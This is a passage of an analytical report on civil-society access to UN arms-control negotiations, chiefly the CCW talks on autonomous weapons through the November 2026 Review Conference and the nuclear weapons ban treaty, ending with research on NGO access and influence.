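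NGOs attend as observers under Chapter 10 of the CCW's rules of procedure, as do the European Union and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war. Observers can submit papers, and chairs have often let them speak on the subject under discussion, whereas many UN meetings limit NGOs to a reserved slot. The parties confirm the rules at the start of each annual meeting and review conference. This used to be a formality, but it lets any single state delay the meeting.

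### What Stop Killer Robots does

Most of the NGOs in these talks belong to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that Human Rights Watch co-founded and that now has more than 300 member organisations. It wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict all others.

Its members speak in the debates and hold side events. On 4 March 2026, the coalition held a lunchtime event during the experts' session, which UNODA listed on its page for the meeting. The flyer (Stop Killer Robots, 2026) announced a new paper on what the talks had achieved and what states should do next. Members also write legal studies. In 2025, Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic gave delegates in New York a study which argued that autonomous weapons violate human rights in peacetime as well as in war.

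The campaigners' most detailed work is on drafts. In August 2024 the experts' chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, introduced a "rolling text", a draft that he revised after each round of comments. Unlike NGOs in the negotiations on the Pact for the Future, the campaigners could read and reply to the draft. In one set of section-by-section comments, Human Rights Watch asked for a ban on systems that target people, the deletion of "lethal" from the definition, and the return of a sentence requiring the weapons' effects to be predictable and explainable. None of these requests succeeded.

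The coalition also lobbies governments between meetings. Its August 2026 briefing, Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), set out what they should do at each of the three UN meetings left that year. It also publishes counts of governments' positions, which help a hesitant foreign ministry see that it would not be alone. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. Stop Killer Robots' *Will states take the next step in 2026?* (2025) counted 46 that November, and a year after Brazil's statement the number was 76. The campaign probably helped, but Brazil and other governments were also recruiting supporters.

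### The career of "meaningful human control"

The British NGO Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. It let campaigners demand that a person really control the use of force, whatever technology a weapon used. By March 2022, 70 parties to the CCW had said they wanted binding rules to ensure such control, according to a Stop Killer Robots count quoted in *We will not weaponise our way out of horror* (Acheson, 2022).

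By May 2025 the chair's draft used a different phrase, "context-appropriate human judgment and control". *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS* (Varella, 2025) describes how states and NGOs argued over it online on 28 May. Austria and Belgium accepted the new phrase but preferred "meaningful". Israel, Russia and the United States opposed even the softer version. Varella and Acheson both write for Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of a women's peace organisation that takes part in the talks.

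The disagreement was about law as much as wording. The US delegate said that no treaty or customary rule requires human control, that states understand the term differently, and that the experts should spell out existing law and the measures that implement it. Britain's delegate agreed that control is not a separate legal requirement, but argued that nobody can comply with the law without it. Austria's delegate replied that states are free to create new concepts for new technology, and that it is their job to do so. Article 36 called the phrase a shorthand that needed specific rules to give it substance, which the draft was already supplying.

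Participants also disagreed about when a human has to be in control. Germany and Australia thought people could exercise most control before the weapon selects a target, for example by limiting where and how long it operates. Human Rights Watch wanted control at the time of the attack, because a commander has to judge whether the likely harm to civilians is excessive in circumstances that change quickly. It added that an off switch is useful only if the operator has time to use it. This is a real difficulty for the German and Australian view, at least in a city, but less so at sea, where Ireland's delegate thought less direct control might be enough.

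The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to the chair's account in a UN transcript. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that it defines lethal autonomous weapons, restricts those that cannot comply with international law, and affirms that compliance requires human control and judgment. But it says that Russia, the United States and others had insisted on cuts:

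- The report no longer refers to the design and development of the weapons, although France and Australia had both said that some control has to be exercised at that stage.
- It covers only international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, instead of all international law. Human rights law, which governs police use of force, drops out.
- It does not mention ethical considerations, such as whether a machine should decide to kill a person even where the law allows the attack.
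- It does not refer to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, the qualities that would let a commander foresee what a weapon will do and investigators find out why it did it.

The campaigners helped get human control, an idea that an NGO had promoted for 13 years, into a text that Russia and the United States accepted. Both countries had opposed a similar phrase the year before. But the text treats human control as a means of complying with existing law, while NGOs had wanted it to be a requirement in its own right. Stop Killer Robots had warned in August that the focus on compliance risked playing down the broader importance of control. The experts never took up its other main demand, a ban on weapons that target people.

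### Three meetings in 2022

Disputes over access became serious after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. At the experts' session of 7 to 11 March, Russia refused to let the meeting start formally. Its delegation complained of discrimination because sanctions made it harder for experts to travel from Moscow. Switzerland replied that it did not restrict Russian officials from entering the country. After two days, Russia agreed to informal discussions with the webcast turned off. NGO staff in Geneva could still take part, but those elsewhere could not, including Reaching Critical Will, which had to rely on second-hand accounts.

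The first demand for expulsion that year came on 29 July, the last day of the next session. The chair, Ambassador Damico of Brazil, had drafted conclusions that included prohibitions and regulations. At 17:15, after private talks with Russia and others, he presented a new draft without them. The meeting moved to a room with no interpreters, recording or webcast, and Russia, citing the rules of procedure, insisted that civil society leave. Stop Killer Robots' *Russia leads an assault on progress at UN discussions* (2022) lists 13 states that spoke against the demand, including the United States, Britain, Pakistan and Mexico. Damico let the NGOs stay, and states accepted the draft at 22:00.

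On Friday 18 November, the annual meeting of the parties also ran out of formal time, at 18:00, and moved to another room. Russia repeated its demand, and a range of states again defended the NGOs. This time the chair, Poland's ambassador, asked the campaigners to leave. States continued meeting for several hours and agreed on 10 days of expert meetings in 2023, although many had wanted 20, according to Stop Killer Robots' *States adopt vacuous CCW report on killer robots* (2022).

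Both accounts come from the organisation that Russia wanted to exclude, so they may omit any reasonable points in Russia's argument. They still show how much depended on the chair, since Russia made the same demand twice and governments gave the same reply, but the two ambassadors who chaired ruled differently.

It is harder to show that the expulsion changed the result. In July the NGOs stayed, and the report still contained no prohibitions or regulations. In November Russia had made clear before they left that it preferred 10 days, and it could have blocked anything longer even if they had stayed. The campaigners did lose the chance to see which governments gave way.

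### Russia's conditions and the reply

From 2023 Russia used the rules of procedure themselves to obstruct proceedings. At the annual meeting of 15 to 17 November 2023, it blocked confirmation of the rules, and the meeting lost more than a day. The parties then worked informally, and observers could not take part in the few substantive sessions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023).

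Russia set out its conditions a year later, at the meeting of 13 to 15 November 2024. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) reports that Russia would confirm the rules only on the understanding that NGOs could attend official plenary meetings, submit papers and speak once each. They would speak in a special segment, after states had finished every substantive item, and "only in a nonpoliticized manner". Russia argued that Chapter 10 was very vague and that observers had politicised past meetings.

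At least 11 states rejected this. Austria's delegate said that under Chapter 10, observers are clearly meant to participate actively in the deliberations, and that a state can already raise a point of order if a speaker strays from the subject. The delegate also recalled that NGOs and the Red Cross had been instrumental in creating the convention. Other delegates pointed out that the meeting was only supposed to confirm the rules. Germany's delegate doubted that an annual meeting had the authority to reinterpret them so drastically, since this would come close to amending them.

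The reply is more convincing on the law. If Chapter 10 is too vague, Russia can propose an amendment, which the other parties can accept or refuse. Russia instead put the burden on them by withholding confirmation, because the meeting could not formally begin without agreed rules. Its position is also inconsistent with the one it takes in the cyber talks, where it argues that restrictions on NGOs in formal meetings also apply to informal ones, while in Geneva it has treated NGOs' rights as applying only to formal meetings.

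States could not settle the matter in 2024 and met informally. The webcast stopped, but the NGOs stayed in the room and spoke on the second and third days. Afterwards the chair of the expert group discussed the rolling text only with the parties. Stop Killer Robots' *First CCW meeting after UNGA resolution maintains status quo* (2024) criticised this as part of a trend towards restricting observers.

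The online consultation of 28 May 2025 included parties and observers together, unlike earlier ones under the same mandate. After that, in den Bosch planned a separate session for civil society on 17 June and two for the parties. Observers did not receive the dates of the parties' sessions. A separate meeting lets NGOs comment at length, but they can't hear and answer a government's objection. On 28 May, Austria, the United States and Article 36 had been able to answer one another. Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that observers again had their own session in January 2026.

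The parties avoided the dispute in 2025 by doing very little at their annual meeting. Varella (2025) writes in *Report of the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties* that they cut the meeting from three days to one, skipped the general debate and finished in 31 minutes. They also seemed to have trouble finding a president for the 2026 Review Conference, which Varella attributes to the earlier procedural fights.

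### A second track in New York

The General Assembly can decide by vote. Its First Committee, where all member states discuss disarmament, passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in November 2023 with 164 states in favour. The later votes went as follows:

| Date | Body | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 November 2024 | First Committee | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| 2 December 2024 | General Assembly | 166 | 3 | 15 |
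| 6 November 2025 | First Committee | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| 29 October 2026 | First Committee | 163 | 5 | 9 |

Resolution 79/62, adopted in December 2024 with Belarus, North Korea and Russia voting against, called for informal talks in New York in 2025. Klare (2024), in *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*, notes that the resolution provided for both NGOs and member states to take part.

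The talks took place on 12 and 13 May 2025. Officials from 96 countries attended, along with UN agencies, the Red Cross and NGOs, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025). At least two dozen of those countries had not joined the CCW. Delegates could also discuss matters that the Geneva talks mostly leave aside. Algeria, El Salvador and Ireland spoke about the right to life, and several Latin American states asked who would be legally responsible when a machine kills unlawfully.

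States still had to bargain over resolutions in the General Assembly, even though it decides by majority vote. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) welcomed the talks as the first in New York to include all states, but complained that a few military powers had drastically lowered the resolution's ambition and kept formal work on an instrument within the CCW. Article 36 thought the resolution fell short of the step towards treaty negotiations that some had hoped for. The 2025 resolution, described in Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), again deferred to the CCW in Geneva, asking it to complete its elements "with a view to future negotiations".

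In October 2026 the committee went further and called for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those that abstained, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. The United States had not opposed the 2024 resolution.

The figure of 163 overstates support for a treaty on the campaigners' terms. The resolution, as the Red Cross describes it, calls on states to negotiate "an instrument", which could be non-binding. By the campaign's own count, about 130 countries supported a legally binding instrument in August 2026. But even the smallest of these groups, the 76 states ready to negotiate, included 70 parties to the CCW, a majority of its members.

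### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW holds a review conference every five years. The seventh opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and had to decide what to do with the experts' report.

Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the others. In a joint statement, they also urged states to ensure meaningful civil society participation throughout the conference (Human Rights Watch, 2026). The Red Cross wanted bans on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the governments pressing for a treaty within a year. A proposal with a later deadline of 2028 had wider support. The United States proposed a five-year process towards a non-binding instrument, and Russia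 has maintained that existing law is enough.

The dispute over observers had resumed before the conference opened. On 12 and 13 November, two annual meetings on the existing protocols about mines and explosive remnants of war ended without adopting their agendas. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia wanted all observers to speak in one segment at the end of the day. The whole segment would have to stop if any party complained that a speaker had been political.

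Ireland's delegate called this "a prospective veto" over what observers say. Germany and others objected that it would let one delegation take over the conference president's powers. The United States also objected to the conditions, as it had in 2022 and 2024, so a government can defend NGOs' presence while opposing the rules they want.

Russia's main target was the EU, which has often used its speaking time to condemn the war in Ukraine. But all 27 EU members are parties to the CCW and can make the same statements themselves. NGOs depend on the observers' slot, so a rule aimed at the EU would hurt NGOs more than the EU.

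Russia blocked the agenda on the Monday, and the president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, halted the meeting before noon. An AFP report reposted by HeadTopics, *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*, says states then worked behind closed doors for much of the week, with only a few public sessions. Early on Saturday the UN described the final round as private consultations with the parties, a format that excludes observers. Campaigners could still lobby in the corridors and talk to the press. The Straits Times reports that Human Rights Watch "told the conference" that inaction would leave civilians "dangerously exposed", but those words are also in the joint statement of 12 November, so they are poor evidence that an NGO spoke in a session.

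### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) follows the mandate through the last days of the talks, in enough detail to suggest that people in the room were passing on what appeared on the screen.

| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
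| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly set out existing humanitarian law |
| Friday night | A protocol; then an instrument with "binding and non-binding provisions", presumed to be a protocol; then the same without the presumption |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

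The conference ended just before 5:00 on 21 November. The group of experts now has two years to develop the instrument and recommend what legal status it should have.

Supporters of a treaty gave up the word "protocol" in Geneva some hours before they lost "negotiate", and giving up "protocol" mattered more. Most reports concentrated on "negotiate", which Russia refused to accept. Its head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow that would have allowed it. But a UN mandate to "elaborate" can still lead to a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly, on a Russian proposal, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced one. That mandate named a convention as the result, as the word "protocol" would have done in Geneva.

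Accounts differ on who was responsible. One diplomat told AFP that a single delegation was actively opposing negotiations. Løvold blames the United States as well as Russia, since both had weakened the text during the week. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said "nobody's innocent" and suggested that other countries were behind Russia. A consensus rule makes responsibility hard to judge from outside, because a government that dislikes a proposal can stay quiet while another blocks it.

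### An achievement or an empty agreement

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible, according to A News. Nakamitsu also regretted that procedural disputes had left no time to review how states carry out the existing convention. The Red Cross said the conference had missed an opportunity. Yeni Şafak reported that Stop Killer Robots described a "watered-down mandate". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute described "an empty agreement".

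The new mandate makes some progress on the previous one. In 2023 the parties told the experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". States later repeated the last four words in the Pact for the Future. The experts must now produce the instrument itself. But they need consensus on every sentence, and a later meeting of the parties will also need consensus to turn the result into a protocol. The September report shows how the consensus rule can affect a widely supported draft on its last day.

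Campaigners have therefore begun to look for an alternative to the CCW. In a radio interview before the conference, Grete Herlofson, the head of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and others to prepare a parallel process. The models are the treaties on anti-personnel mines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008), which willing states negotiated on their own, and the nuclear ban, which states negotiated through the General Assembly.

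The case for staying is that the CCW includes the countries building these weapons. China, France, India, Israel and the United States were among those that defended it in 2024 as the right forum. Brazil's delegate accepted that having all the major players present was an advantage, but said it should not become an excuse for "indefinite delays". A treaty without Russia and the United States would not bind the armies that worry campaigners most, though it could still restrict other buyers and make the weapons harder to defend in public. The choice between such a treaty and a weaker text that includes the major powers depends largely on whether those powers would ever accept a binding one, and there was little sign of that on the night of 20 November.

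Stop Killer Robots has also pointed governments to Article 8 of the convention, which lets any party propose a new protocol in writing. If a majority of parties agrees (currently 65), the UN must call a conference open to all states. The 70 parties that support negotiations would be enough. However, the conference must adopt a protocol in the same manner as the CCW itself, which states adopted by consensus in 1980, so Russia could attend and argue that it still has a veto over the result.

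## The nuclear ban treaty: negotiation by vote with NGOs in the room

States have already negotiated one weapons treaty without giving the countries that own the weapons a veto. On 7 July 2017, a UN conference in New York adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 votes to 1. Its members may not develop, test, make, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. The treaty came into force in January 2021 and now has 75 parties. Campaigners helped start the process, spoke at the conference and have a right under the treaty to attend its meetings. None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part in the negotiations, and none has joined the treaty.

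### The humanitarian conferences of 2013 and 2014

For decades, governments had discussed nuclear weapons mainly as a matter of state security, asking whether deterrence prevented war and how arsenals could shrink without upsetting the balance. The nuclear-armed states had the most authority because they held both the weapons and the secret information about them.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, is meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and lead to disarmament. At its 2010 review conference, states without nuclear weapons raised the "catastrophic humanitarian consequences" of any use. Norway, Mexico and Austria then hosted three conferences in 2013 and 2014, where survivors and other experts described what nuclear explosions and tests do to people and the environment. Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) recounts these conferences and presents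 the nuclear ban as a model for dealing with autonomous weapons.

Doctors and survivors know more about what nuclear weapons do to people than most generals do. Focusing on those effects also gave every country a stake, since fallout crosses borders. The humanitarian argument makes the chance that deterrence fails much harder to ignore, and the treaty's parties later stressed the risk of a detonation "by accident, miscalculation or design" in the declaration annexed to the United Nations' *Report of the first Meeting of States Parties* (2022). The argument doesn't refute deterrence, though, because someone can agree that nuclear war would be a catastrophe and still think that fear of it keeps the peace.

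The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), a coalition of NGOs, took this argument to governments and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2017. Human Rights Watch credits civil society and international organisations, notably ICAN and the Red Cross, with emphasising humanitarian goals at the conferences and later in the negotiations. Ireland's delegate said in 2017 that states would not have got so far without civil society's support and advocacy.

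Starting negotiations still required governments' votes. The third conference led to a "Humanitarian Pledge" calling for binding law, which 127 states endorsed. After the NPT review of 2015 ended without agreement, 138 members of the General Assembly voted to set up a working group, which recommended a new treaty. On 23 December 2016 the Assembly approved negotiations by 113 votes to 35, with 13 abstentions, according to Ware (2017).

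### The rules of the 2017 conference

The Assembly's mandate for the conference provided for the "participation and contribution" of civil society. Unless the conference agreed otherwise, it would follow the Assembly's rules of procedure, which allow voting (United Nations, *UN Conference on Treaty to Prohibit Nuclear Weapons*, 2017). More than 100 states met on 16 February 2017 to settle the arrangements. Most of their debate was about NGOs (Pytlak and Acheson, *States discuss rules for nuclear ban negotiations*, 2017).

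The draft rule on NGOs came from NPT meetings. Iran, with Syria's support, wanted to change "participation" to "attendance" and to admit NGOs only if no state objected. Ireland refused to let one state veto an NGO, and more than a dozen speakers wanted to keep the draft as it was.

Ireland and Iran worked out a compromise over lunch under which a state could object to an NGO and would give its reasons "on a voluntary basis". Mexico complained that this was not transparent. States eventually moved the sentence to a footnote, as Nicaragua had suggested, and accepted Austria's request that all states see any objections. The word "participation" stayed. Neither Iran nor Syria had signed the treaty by March 2026.

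The phrase about voluntary reasons also appears in the rules of the cyber security talks, but the nuclear conference gave objectors less power. Groups with consultative status got in automatically, and the conference itself decided whether to admit the others, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Nuclear weapon ban treaty negotiations* (2017).

NGOs had 15 minutes per topic to speak at the end of each day, and they could submit papers of up to five pages. The United Nations' official report on the conference, *Rapport de la conférence des Nations Unies pour la négociation d'un instrument* (2017), lists 49 numbered working papers from NGOs and only four from states. The comparison overstates the NGOs' role, since delegates could propose wording from the floor without writing a paper. Reaching Critical Will, which coordinated the NGOs, gave delegates a daily newsletter of reports and analysis.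 NGO participants had to arrange and pay for their own travel, and neither the UN nor the coordinator would write letters to support their visa applications.

States discussed the voting rule in an informal session that NGOs could not attend. In June and July they held several open plenaries but negotiated the final text in meetings closed to NGOs and the Red Cross. Human Rights Watch calls this "a serious omission". In the independent talks on cluster munitions, campaigners had almost the same standing as states, although they could not formally propose wording.

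NGOs could at least read the drafts. On 5 July 2017, the Arms Control Association, an American NGO, submitted recommendations on a draft dated 3 July. This was late for changes, since the treaty was adopted two days later. The recommendations appear in the United Nations' list of NGO papers, misleadingly titled *2017 Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation* (2017).

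On 27 March the conference adopted rules that required a two-thirds majority for decisions on substance. *Global Nuke Ban Adopted at U.N* (Tabirian, 2017) reports that the Netherlands cast the only vote against the treaty and Singapore abstained. Under a consensus rule, the Dutch objection would have blocked the treaty.

### The duty to help victims

NGO influence is easiest to trace in Article 6, on victims and the environment. The treaty's text, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), requires each party to help people under its jurisdiction who have been harmed by nuclear weapons or tests, including with medical care, rehabilitation and psychological support. Parties must also take steps to clean up contaminated land.

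According to Human Rights Watch, the International Campaign to Ban Landmines successfully lobbied for a similar provision on victim assistance in the 1997 treaty on anti-personnel mines. Article 6 closely resembles the fuller duty states later included in the cluster munitions treaty. At the 2017 conference, survivors described their experiences and a Harvard Law School clinic submitted three papers. On 19 June, states debated their obligations to victims.

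This is good evidence that NGOs helped bring victim assistance into weapons treaties, but weaker evidence that they changed the wording of the 2017 treaty. The conference's report does not link any clause to a particular NGO. Human Rights Watch says that civil society and survivors informed the final language, but Bonnie Docherty, its account's main author, also teaches at the Harvard clinic.

Article 6 gives the country where the victims live the first duty to help them. Kazakhstan and Kiribati, both test sites for other countries' weapons, are parties to the treaty. Under Article 7, a party that has used or tested nuclear weapons must help the countries it affected. This duty currently applies to no party, because the states that carried out the tests have not joined.

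### ICAN and the scientists in treaty meetings

Under Article 8 of the treaty, parties must invite relevant NGOs to their meetings and review conferences as observers. Changing this article would take a two-thirds majority of the parties. This protects NGO access better than the arrangements for the autonomous weapons talks, where Russia has been able to withhold confirmation of the rules each year.

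The parties adopted detailed rules at their first meeting, in Vienna in June 2022. The draft they considered, the United Nations' *Provisional rules of procedure of the Meeting of States Parties* (2022), treats ICAN differently from other NGOs.

| | ICAN | Other NGOs |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | Named in the rules, with the Red Cross and UN bodies | Open to groups with consultative status; others on a non-objection basis, with final approval by the meeting |
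| Speaking | Same rights as parties, except on procedural motions and points of order | Normally after parties and signatories |
| Papers | Same rights as parties | Sent to delegations, but not as official documents |
| Decisions | No part | No part |

Few NGOs have such a strong position in the UN. A draft decision from 2022 also made ICAN and the Red Cross observers on the committee that coordinates work between meetings (United Nations, 2022). The drawback is that ICAN has much better access than groups that might disagree with its strategy.

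The number of other NGOs attending rose from 85 in 2022 to 163 in March 2025. ICAN's Melissa Parke addressed the opening session of the 2025 meeting, as did a representative of Japanese atomic bomb survivors and a speaker for other affected communities, according to the United Nations' *Draft report of the third Meeting of States Parties* (2025).

In 2022 the parties also decided to set up a Scientific Advisory Group. Its co-chairs presented a report and a working paper to the 2025 meeting and took questions from delegations. One co-chair, Zia Mian, who co-directs a Princeton University programme on science and security, also joined a panel on the risks of nuclear conflict. Such advice is valuable to governments that have never run a nuclear weapons programme. But in 2025, group members from the poorest countries and small island states could receive travel money only if funds remained after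 the UN had paid for eligible government delegates.

### The first Review Conference

The parties held their first Review Conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026, with Ambassador Xolisa Mabhongo of South Africa presiding. They adopted a declaration that rejects "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts, doctrines and policies", according to Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*. They also called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control, because AI in command and early-warning systems could increase the danger. VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference* reports that both NGOs and governments had raised this concern during the debate.

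The most practical result was a UN-managed programme that will match communities harmed by nuclear explosions with offers of help from governments, NGOs and others. The parties put off creating an international trust fund for victims and clean-up (Associated Press in the Los Angeles Times, *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure*, 2026) and instead set up a special committee to work on it (Jiji, *核禁条約、再検討会議が閉幕*, in Japanese). They will meet again in November 2028, with Indonesia presiding.

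The Associated Press counted 75 parties, 26 signatories and 46 observers, almost 150 countries in all. Attendance was probably lower, since only 55 parties came to the 2025 meeting and 26 is about the total number of states that have signed without ratifying. The UN's reports on earlier meetings also count such signatories as observers, so the AP may have counted some states twice.

### The states that stayed away

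A critic can argue that campaigners gained access to a negotiation that could not eliminate any warheads. The nine nuclear-armed states had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, about 90% of them American or Russian, and the treaty binds none of those states. Most of its parties had already renounced nuclear weapons under the NPT, so they gave up little by joining. It may also have been easy to open the talks to campaigners, because few of the governments taking part had weapons or military secrets to protect.

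The absences also affected the quality of the text. India's delegate said in February 2017 that India had abstained on the mandate partly because the mandate lacked international verification measures. The treaty does not name an authority to verify disarmament and leaves the parties to choose one later. In 2022 the parties, none of them nuclear-armed, gave any nuclear-armed state that joins 10 years to destroy its weapons, with a possible extension of five, according to the Stockholm research institute SIPRI.

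NGOs probably did not drive the nuclear powers away, though. The conference took its rule on NGOs from NPT meetings, which the main nuclear powers attend. China and India sent delegates to the organisational meeting, where India asked whether the conference would uphold consensus. Article 36's *States begin historic negotiations to ban nuclear weapons, whilst US protests outside* attributes the absences to the lack of a veto. Article 36 campaigned for the ban, but its explanation fits the sequence of events. The trade-off is therefore mainly between majority voting and the participation of powerful states. Voting helped NGOs because it let their allies adopt a ban that the nuclear powers opposed.

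Supporters of the treaty can point out that talks that include the nuclear powers have not produced disarmament either. In May 2026 the NPT review ended without agreement for the third time in a row. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that negotiators had already dropped concerns about North Korea's nuclear programme and a direct call for new arms talks between the United States and Russia.

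Their larger claim is that a ban changes what governments consider acceptable, even those that reject it. The best evidence comes from bans on other weapons. By 2022 many countries outside the cluster munitions treaty were phasing the weapons out, according to Human Rights Watch. But in 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland decided to leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines because of the threat from Russia, so such norms can weaken when governments feel unsafe.

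There is little sign of a similar effect on nuclear weapons. In 2022 the parties themselves wrote that no nuclear-armed state was taking "any serious steps" to rely less on them. At the opening of the Review Conference, Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said nuclear weapons were becoming more prominent in security doctrines (Africanews' *South Africa says global tensions 'no reason' to slow down nuclear disarmament* (2026)).

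The NGO Article 36 argued in 2017 that prohibiting a weapon stigmatizes it and limits the money available to produce it. The treaty forbids parties to assist anyone in a banned activity, and campaigners can use this rule to press banks and pension funds to sell shares in weapons makers. But the treaty does not mention investment, and governments pay for their arsenals from public budgets, which a bank's decision barely affects. In their 2022 declaration, the parties complained that all nuclear-armed states are spending "vast sums" on their weapons.

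Parke said that the Review Conference had already influenced two nuclear powers. Britain opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests the week before the conference, and France expanded its compensation law for test victims during it. The timing is consistent with Parke's claim, but veterans and affected communities had campaigned for recognition long before the treaty existed. Neither measure affects current arsenals.

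The treaty's meetings provide limited evidence of what happens when more powerful states attend. Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Norway, all members of the US-led NATO alliance, observed the first meeting in 2022. All but the Netherlands returned in 2023. A draft declaration that year opposed nuclear sharing, in which a country hosts an ally's nuclear bombs, as Belgium and Germany do. The parties removed the explicit reference from the final text, according to the Kyodo report *Nuclear arms ban treaty confab warns of 'existential threat to humanity'*, published in Japan Today. The report does not identify who requested the change. The observers had no vote, but the parties had an obvious reason to avoid offending them.

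The parties kept some of their strong language. Their 2023 declaration still calls nuclear weapons themselves an "existential threat to humanity", whereas the Pact for the Future applies that description only to nuclear war. The parties called deterrence a "fallacy" in 2022, when four NATO members attended as observers, and did so again in 2026. No NATO member observed in 2025 or 2026.

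## What research says about access, influence and representation

Researchers have compared how open international organisations are to outside groups, and have tried to measure whether admitting these groups changes what governments decide. Access is easier to study than influence because organisations put their access rules in writing, while influence leaves much less of a record. Most of the statistical evidence on influence comes from surveys of NGOs and from climate talks, and little of it covers weapons or AI.

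### How far organisations have opened up

Tallberg, Sommerer and colleagues found in *The opening up of international organizations* (2013) that virtually all international organisations now involve NGOs, companies and scientists in policymaking at some level. Their 2014 article, *Explaining the Transnational Design of International Organizations*, reports data they coded from the written rules of 298 councils, committees and secretariats in a random sample of 50 organisations, covering 1950 to 2010.

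The researchers rated each arrangement from 0 to 4 for depth (1 might mean watching a meeting, and 4 a right to vote) and from 0 to 4 for range, or how widely eligibility extends. They added the two ratings and multiplied the sum by weights for how permanent the access was and how firmly the law protected it. Consultative status at ECOSOC gets 3 for depth and 2 for range, and both weights are 1, so it scores 5. ECOSOC's two other arrangements score lower and bring its average down to 2.4, three times the average for all bodies.

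Openness grew slowly until 1990 and quickly afterwards, mostly because existing bodies changed their rules, but 86 bodies were still completely closed in 2010. Human rights bodies were by far the most open, and finance and security bodies the least. Bodies that check whether states comply with rules were also much more open than bodies that make decisions. The cyber security and autonomous weapons talks deal with security and involve decision-making, so the trouble NGOs have had there fits both patterns.

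According to the statistical analysis, international organisations open up when they need outside expertise or services and when more of their members are democracies. They stay closed where states fear for their sovereignty. The analysis gave less support to the common view that a norm of participation has spread through world politics. Tallberg and colleagues think earlier scholars overrated this norm because they concentrated on famous organisations such as the UN and the EU. The index covers only formal rules, so it misses informal access, such as a diplomat passing a draft to an NGO.

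### Information in exchange for access

*NGO Influence in International Organizations* (Tallberg, Dellmuth and colleagues, 2015) tested a theory from research on national lobbying. In this theory, NGOs give officials information they lack in exchange for access. The information is slanted, so policy shifts a little towards what the NGO wants.

Researchers approached 900 randomly chosen NGOs in 2011 and 2012, and 423 completed the survey. Of these, 223 answered about the UN's central bodies and the rest about the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) or one of three regional organisations. Each rated its own impact on policy from 1 to 10. The researchers counted business associations, unions and research institutes as NGOs.

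At the UN, a group that very commonly supplied expertise and information about people's views scored about 2.3 points higher than one that supplied none. Going from no opportunities for involvement to many added about 1.6 points at the UN, 3.3 at UNEP and 3.6 in the regional organisations. A group's staff size and its efforts to mobilise public opinion made no clear difference at the UN. Working with companies seemed to help, but the effect was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for the issues each group worked on.

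The survey's reliance on self-ratings is an obvious weakness. The researchers checked whether groups that depend on membership fees rated themselves higher than others, and whether business groups played down their impact, and found neither. They also interviewed 19 diplomats and UN officials, who did not consider any of these types more influential. But these checks only compare types of NGO with each other, so they would miss exaggeration common to all of them. A group that feels welcome may also rate both its access and its influence highly, which would link the two in the survey even if diplomats ignored everything the group said. The 1.6 points are therefore good evidence that NGOs with access feel more influential, but weaker evidence that they actually have more influence.

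One French diplomat told the researchers that a loud message is useless if it does not fit into the diplomatic process. *Public pressure versus lobbying*, a study of climate talks, concluded instead that NGOs have the most influence when they use the media to mobilise public pressure. Both may be right, because climate summits get wide press coverage, while few voters have heard of the Global Mechanism on cyber security.

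### Who gets onto a national delegation

*A closer look at the information provision rationale* (Böhmelt, 2012) examines who got places on national delegations at the UN climate talks between 1995 and 2004. About 24% of delegations in that period had a member from civil society, counting business as part of civil society.

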